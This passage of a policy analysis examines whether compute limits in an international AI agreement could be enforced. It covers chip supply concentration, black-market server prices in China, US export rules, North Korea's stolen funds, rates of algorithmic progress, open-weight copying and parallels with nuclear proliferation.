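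Other states can discover a project without stopping it. The United States knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1979, 19 years before Pakistan's first nuclear test. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how states would respond to a violation, so their size limits show when other states would find out, not whether they would act.

### Why a state can't easily make its own chips

A defiant project can build as large as it likes, but very few companies can supply the chips it needs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments can therefore block a sale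 at several points.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would make it possible under an agreement to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or to halt production if tracking failed. They also judge that no state can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because such a factory is too large and complex. They assess only the technical questions, not whether governments and companies would cooperate.

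Nuclear suppliers had much less control, because Pakistan could build more centrifuges at home once it had the designs and some key imported parts. Denying parts delayed nuclear programs and raised their cost, but each working centrifuge let the state produce more bomb material, which lasted.

Buying AI chips does not help a state make more of them, and the chips lose value quickly. A state cut off from suppliers can keep using the chips it has, but it falls further behind each time other developers buy a new generation. The closest equivalent to Pakistan's centrifuge plant would be a complete chip industry, which China has spent many years and a great deal of money trying to build.

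### What chips cost under export controls

The best evidence on prices comes from China, where dealers sell Nvidia's eight-chip B300 servers despite American export controls. In June 2026, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing Chinese dealers interviewed by the Financial Times, reported that the price had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (about $550,000). According to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), the server then cost about $1.1 million in China and $400,000 in the United States.

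The price nearly tripled again by late autumn. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $2.8 million in early November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million later that month.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
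|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | $0.55 million | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | almost $1 million | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 2.8 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | – |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5–6 |

The first three multiples are based on the June price of $400,000. Ferreira's multiple implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000, so either prices rose in the United States too or the reports compare different versions of the server.

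These are dealers' asking prices, and some buyers may have paid less. At the American rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, a server that was never idle would earn about $500,000 a year. A buyer who paid $3 million would need six years to recover the money, longer than such hardware usually stays useful at the frontier. Either Chinese customers pay far higher rents, or some buyers care more about having the chips than about profit, as a government breaking an agreement would.

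The table below shows how a premium of 5.5 times the normal price for servers and networks would change the count of states. It assumes that the hardware lasts four years and that the cost of buildings, electricity and staff stays the same. The yearly cost of a gigawatt then rises from about $10 billion to $46 billion.

| Project | Normal yearly price | States able to pay at 0.5% of GDP | Yearly price with the premium | States able to pay at 0.5% of GDP |
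|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up project | $0.5 billion | 80 | $1.7 billion | 37–54 |
| Frontier developer of 2025 | $10 billion | 15 | $29 billion | 2 |

The corrected numbers still assume that sellers have enough stock. The catch-up project would need about 1,900 eight-chip servers, and the frontier project about 30,000. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale in November. By early December, resellers in Shenzhen had none left and were offering older chips instead, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). If sellers could fill an order for 30,000 servers at all, it would drive the price far above any in the table.

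An agreement that both the United States and China enforced would probably reduce the supply further. Today's controls are mainly American, and dealers in China advertise openly. According to Stan, one vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Those sales show that buyers can get around the controls, but also that much of this trade passes through China, whose government could do more to stop it.

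### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the problem of importing Nvidia chips by renting them in another country. The US Commerce Department blocked much of this renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on shipping chips.

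Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centers together. It also applies if the data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that were already serving these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

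The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. In a year, that many chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run more than twice. The rule is therefore strict enough to hinder a catch-up project, but it still allows a customer far more than the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement.

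The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Shipments to qualifying American-owned companies are exempt. The rule would make it harder for any of these countries to stockpile chips before breaking an agreement.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

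Chips are only one cause of the delays. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027. A source told The Business Times about both problems but did not estimate how much each contributed.

These forecasts describe a delay to Chinese frontier work, not its end. China is by far the best placed of the states under US restrictions, because it has experienced developers, a large stock of Nvidia chips and its own chipmakers. A state with none of these would lose much more than six months.

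Server prices rose most sharply before the rule, which suggests that earlier enforcement and strong demand had already made chips scarce. B300 rents in China have risen by almost 10% since mid-November, according to 方, while American rents fell by 7% from October. Nvidia had also imposed its own 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on partners that rent out its chips abroad, Downing reports.

### What North Korea could buy with $6.3 billion

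North Korea is a useful test because it recently obtained far more money than its economy could provide. The FBI blames it for stealing more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance around 29 October 2026 (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). That sum is a quarter of North Korea's GDP and almost ten times ICAN's estimate of its yearly nuclear spending. It is also about twice the highest South Korean government estimate for the whole nuclear and missile program up to 2013, although one anonymous expert's figure is slightly higher.

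North Korea can't spend all of it. Companies and investigators had frozen about $3 billion by early November, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The hackers usually hand stolen money to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Nobody has published the terms, so the table shows what North Korea could buy if it kept all or half of the remaining $3.3 billion.

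| Money available | At normal prices, including the building | At $3 million per server, hardware only |
|---|---|---|
| $3.3 billion | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 22,000 H100-equivalents |
| $1.65 billion | 50,000 H100-equivalents | 11,000 H100-equivalents |

At normal prices, the stolen money would pay for the largest site that inspectors might miss. At Chinese resale prices, it would buy 1,100 servers, somewhat fewer than a catch-up project needs, leaving nothing for a building or staff. The buyer would also have to find those servers in a market that had sold out. Together they would draw about 19 megawatts, well above the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

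The same money would buy much more in a nuclear program, where most of the work uses local labor and uranium. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's entire enrichment effort cost less than an eighth of the unfrozen money. An AI project has to import nearly all its hardware from sellers who risk prosecution with every shipment.

The theft does show a weakness in using GDP to rule states out. Greig reports that suspected North Korean hackers have stolen more than $13 billion since 2021. If that total includes the Binance theft, the other thefts averaged over $1 billion a year before freezes and launderers' fees. That is about three times North Korea's recorded exports in 2024. The country barely passes the GDP test for a catch-up project, and only at 2%, but stolen money could cover the normal price. Chips and experienced developers would be harder to get.

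### Domestic chips and copied models

The strongest objection to this argument is that chip denial encourages states to find substitutes. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to 方. Huawei's systems cost more and use more power than Nvidia's for the same computing, but the added expense is much smaller than a premium of five or six times. Domestic production therefore limits how much chip denial can raise China's costs, as long as Chinese factories can make enough chips.

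Other states would benefit only if China sold to them. The draft agreement would have China help lead the coalition and would require it to refuse such sales. If China stayed outside or enforced the agreement loosely, a defiant state would have a second supplier, and American controls alone would no longer determine how much computing it could get. American policy may also change, since President Trump has said that the United States might let China buy the current generation of Nvidia chips in two or three years, once a newer one is available.

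Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the usual example of how far a developer can get with limited hardware. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes it as approaching the performance of the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively small computing resources. But Moonshot faces allegations that it copied capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, Moonshot had access to American technology despite the controls, and K3 does not show what a developer can do without it.

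Moonshot also ran short of chips after the release and stopped taking new subscribers in July because it could not meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A state project with no customers would avoid that problem, so commercial trouble at Chinese companies is a poor measure of what a government could achieve with the same hardware.

A state could avoid nearly all the cost of development by stealing a model or downloading an open-weight one, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers learned in training). The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. Neither route would let the state keep up with later advances, which still take research computing. But an agreement meant to keep dangerous models from certain actors would fail as soon as one of them obtained such a model. The November rule formally removed an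 export control category for model weights that the previous administration had created and the current one had declined to enforce, so it doesn't address this risk.

Running a model takes far less hardware than developing it. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits in the memory of two B300 servers. At $3 million each, the servers would cost less than 0.2% of the unfrozen Binance money. They could serve only a small group of users, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would again need a large cluster.

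## Whether falling costs let more states in

The cost of building a model as good as the best of 2025 falls every year, so more states can afford to build one. Fewer can afford to match the leading developers, because the cost of doing that is rising. At a middle estimate of the rate of decline, a project that cost $10 billion in 2025 would cost $0.5 billion about two and a half years later. If states were willing to spend 0.5% of GDP, the number that could afford the project would rise from 15 to 80.

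### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Better chips account for part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will grow by about 30% a year. Newer Epoch AI figures show growth of 49% a year since 2023.

Better training methods and data save more. Researchers usually call this saving algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's estimate that the compute needed in pre-training halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with an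 interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, they measured how much capability rises with compute alone. They counted the rest of the improvement at the frontier as algorithmic progress:

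yearly reduction in compute = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Here 0.297 is the capability that frontier models gained each year beyond what more compute explains, and 0.168 is the gain from multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's personal best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. That study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill criticized this assumption and argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, a criticism Ho takes seriously.

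The highest rates come from studying only developers who are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the smallest training run that has reached each score on a combined benchmark index. The size of that run falls by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, but results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The post's overall forecast is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

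At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the model size stay fixed.

Some much larger estimates of falling costs are for using a model rather than developing one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds yearly falls of 5-fold to 10-fold for frontier models on difficult benchmarks. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so applying these figures to a state's project would understate its cost.

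### Whether small developers get the same gains

Training efficiency may improve more slowly than average for a state with a modest cluster. The 2024 study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for that gain by removing well-known improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100.

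Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more at larger scale. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, which modern language models use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with the most compute. But their largest test model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any they tested.

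Evidence from released models suggests that small developers gain a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 6-fold a year. When the researchers included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

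These results are compatible if much of the progress comes from better data, as Ho suspects. Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes in model design, while the developers of the released models also had better data, some of it generated by larger models. A small developer's costs may therefore fall quickly only while it can get such data, and a state cut off from the leading models might not be able to get it.

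### A timetable for the $10 billion project

If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year and a dollar buys h times as much computing, the price of a fixed capability is:

price after t years = starting price ÷ (a × h)^t

Rearranging this gives the time a price takes to fall:

years = ln(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ ln(a × h)

An 8.4-month halving time gives a = 2.7. With h = 1.3, the price falls by a factor of 2.7 × 1.3 ≈ 3.5 a year. At that rate, a fall from $10 billion to $0.5 billion, a factor of 20, takes ln 20 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 2.4 years.

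The table shows how many years the price takes to reach each level when a is 1.6 (slow), 2.7 (middle), 6 (fast) or 20 (fast with copying). Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 excludes models trained by distillation, while the estimate of 20 includes them. The counts of states use the minimum-GDP rule at 0.5% of GDP, with GDP held at its 2026 level.

| Price per year | States able to pay | Slow | Middle | Fast | Fast with copying |
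|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | 22 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $2.5 billion | 37 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $1.25 billion | 54 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $0.5 billion | 80 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| $0.25 billion | 98 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Starting from mid-2025, the price falls to $0.5 billion in mid-2029 at the slow rate, in late 2027 at the middle rate and around the end of 2026 at the fast rate. These differences are small for an agreement meant to last decades, since even the slow rate lets in 65 more states in about four years.

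The formula treats the whole cost as computing, but staff costs don't fall in the same way. Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 16 times the average of $0.28 billion at MiniMax and Z.ai. If a state could keep its other costs as low as those two companies did, at about $0.2 billion, its total cost would fall to $0.5 billion slightly sooner than the table shows. If it needed Anthropic's level of staff and other spending, its total would never fall that far, because those alone cost around $5 billion.

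A state that can't buy newer chips also loses the benefit of better hardware. Without hardware improvement (h = 1), the 20-fold fall in cost takes 6.4 years at the slow rate, 3.0 at the middle rate and 1.7 at the fast rate. Black-market prices, which raised the cost of the $10 billion project to $29 billion, would add another 1.1 years at the middle rate. On these figures, export controls delay the state by a little under two years in total, if it can find enough chips at all.

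### Why the leaders stay ahead

Frontier projects get more expensive over the same years. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2023, and Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total compute spending, including the cost of serving customers, is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

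If the cost of a frontier project grows 2.4-fold a year from the $40 billion ceiling for late 2026, it would reach $96 billion in late 2027. Only the United States and China could pay that with 0.5% of GDP. If the cost grows 3.5-fold, it would reach $140 billion, which only the United States could pay. Even at the slower rate, it would reach $230 billion after two years, more than 0.5% of any country's GDP. These are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because companies may run out of willing investors before then.

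In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how the same improvements can both spread a capability and keep the leaders ahead. In their model, money buys computing operations, which produce performance. When chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

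The paper illustrates the argument with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor is the first to build a model with a new capability. As efficiency improves, the company and eventually the individual can build one too, but by then the large investor has a much better model. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by 2021 that accuracy didn't give anyone a lead.

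Rising budgets widen the gap further. Suppose a state spends $0.5 billion a year, while a leader starts at $10 billion and increases its spending by a factor of 2.4 each year. At the middle rate of progress, the state can match the leader's original model after 2.4 years. By then the leader is spending $81 billion a year, which is 160 times as much as the state, up from 20 times at the start.

Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain. When performance reaches a ceiling like this, the access effect can continue while the performance effect fades. But in direct contests such as financial trading, even a very small lead can be worth a great deal.

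Secrecy can slow the rate at which falling costs let more states build frontier AI. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery, but a state with no established AI companies is badly placed to benefit from any of these.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

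Epoch AI's 2025 projections show both trends. Epoch estimated how many notable models would use more than 10^26 FLOP in training, a threshold Grok 3 was the first to pass, in February 2025. It combined projections of spending, hardware efficiency and training time with how developers have historically divided compute between large and small models.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models near the frontier in 2030 |
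|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The threshold counts are cumulative, while the last column counts models from a single year that were trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, the number of models above the fixed threshold grows almost 8-fold in three years, but the number near the frontier grows by only 11% a year.

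The projections count models rather than states. One company can release several models, and most of the developers could be in the United States and China. The projections also assume that no regulation limits the number of models, so they describe the outcome an agreement would have to prevent.

The method also leaves out algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.7-fold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2030 would produce a model as good as one that needed 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP five years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and better models each year. The draft agreement's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^26. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP.

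### Whether danger lies in a level or a lead

Some abilities would be dangerous once a model reached a fixed level. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, better models elsewhere may not help much. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone uses one model to design a toxic agent, and even a somewhat better model may not find a cure. For abilities like this, the relevant price is the falling one for reaching a fixed level, and the number of states that can pay it rises from 15 to 80.

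Other dangers depend on how far one state is ahead of its rivals. A government that fears a rival's military advantage cares about the best model in the world, and only two states could compete to build it, a number that may fall. The danger from hacking depends only partly on who is ahead. A leader can use its better model to find and repair weaknesses before others exploit them, but this only works while the leader stays ahead and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs.

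Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which no developer has built. The cost of building it is unknown, so it cannot go into the formula. But algorithmic progress lowers that cost every year, even if nobody tries to build it.

### What a halt at the frontier would change

An agreement that stopped frontier development would also stop the cost of reaching the frontier from rising, and other developers would be catching up to a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

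How long a limit on training compute remains useful depends on how quickly research reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The largest known training run as of mid-2025 used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 400 times the draft agreement's limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor *a* each year, a run at the limit could match that run's model after ln 400 / ln *a* years.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years until a run at 10^24 FLOP matches mid-2025 |
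|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (hypothetical, with strict research limits) | 33 |
| 1.6-fold | 13 |
| 2.7-fold | 6.0 |
| 6-fold | 3.3 |
| 20-fold | 2.0 |

Limiting chips alone could not extend six years to 33. Barnett (2026) therefore argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need to restrict research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the compute limit and monitoring ever smaller clusters. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and controlling compute would no longer work.

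The halt might slow such research even without a specific ban. The leading companies have the most researchers and the largest experiment budgets, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. A cap on scale would end that part of the progress. But many innovations take only a few chips to develop, so a determined state could continue some of the work in secret.

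Barnett suggests that governments track researchers and interview them regularly. This monitoring would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms come mostly from intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early. An agreement that let states keep running their existing models might then leave them able to lower costs further.

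Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as training gets cheaper and violating an agreement takes less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first of the main enforcement tasks to fail. Monitoring declared chips holds up better because inspectors watch every one, no matter how few a violation would take.

In a year, the largest site that inspectors might miss could complete a final training run using 20–45% as much compute as the mid-2025 record. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 2.7-fold each year, that gap closes in 0.8 to 1.6 years. A hidden site could therefore match the best models of mid-2025 by early 2027, if not already.

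### Copying existing models

Unlike general progress, copying lowers costs only when someone else has already paid to build a better model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

Open weights lower the cost further, since a state that downloads them pays nothing to develop the model. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with that of leading closed models. The table gives the results that Woodward and Rogoyski report.

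| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control through 41 recent flaws in a browser engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6–7 |

Kimi K3 is clearly weaker than the closed models, but it completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not block the attempt. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary customers.

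Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also measures the gap in time. It finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a combined index of hacking ability, is at the level closed frontier models had reached 6–7 months earlier. Neither result is strong evidence about other skills. Models from developers who copy others may also do better on published tests than in real use.

Even so, the short lag is hard to explain by general progress alone. Z.ai was spending about $0.6 billion a year in mid-2025. If it has since tripled its budget to nearly $2 billion, it spent a fifth as much to match, about half a year later, a frontier that had cost more than $10 billion a year. A 5-fold fall in price takes 1.3 years at the middle rate and six months at the fast rate with copying. Z.ai's 2026 budget is an assumption, but even if it were twice as large, the price would have fallen faster than the middle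 rate.

If the leaders stopped at some frontier under an agreement, followers could use distillation to approach it but would get little help in passing it, because distillation mostly passes on what the stronger model can already do. Distillation would become harder if the leaders also restricted access to their models. Open weights released before the agreement would remain available permanently, because nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. Any state with a few servers can run open models, so the number of states that can afford development does not limit how many can have the capabilities those models already provide.

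### Cheaper enrichment and the number of nuclear states

Nuclear weapons of a given capability became much cheaper to build, but few states acquired them. The gas centrifuge made enrichment far cheaper than it was at Oak Ridge. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only six had them in 1970, and nine have them now.

Many more states could have paid for nuclear weapons than have built them. The $450 million requested for Pakistan's weapons program in 1975 is worth about $2.8 billion at today's US consumer prices, or $350 million a year over eight years. A state could cover that with 0.5% of its GDP if its economy were at least $70 billion, and more than 80 states have economies that large. About one in nine of them has nuclear weapons. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have not built any, although they operate centrifuge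 plants for civilian fuel.

Cheaper enrichment gave poorer states a way to pursue nuclear weapons, though it did not make most states want them. A.Q. Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, none of which could easily have built a plant like K-25.

Several other things limited the number of nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave most states some assurance, backed by inspections, that their neighbors weren't building weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop weapons programs in the 1970s. Suppliers restricted sales of key parts, and some governments lacked the engineers. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these mattered.

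The measures that limited the spread of nuclear weapons would not all work as well for AI. A bomb has almost no civilian use, while nearly every government wants capable AI for its economy. An ally can offer access to its models so that a state doesn't have to build its own, but the American cutoff of June 2026 showed how quickly that access can disappear. Other states would also have less time to respond. Pakistan and North Korea each took more than 25 years to reach a first test, whereas the price of a given level of AI capability can fall 20-fold in two or three years.

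Supply controls may carry over to AI better, since chips are harder to make domestically than centrifuges. If one in nine of the 80 states able to pay $0.5 billion went ahead, there would be about nine AI projects. But that ratio is the result of decades of nuclear inspections, alliances and pressure, and states would have to build most of these from nothing for an AI agreement while costs were falling.
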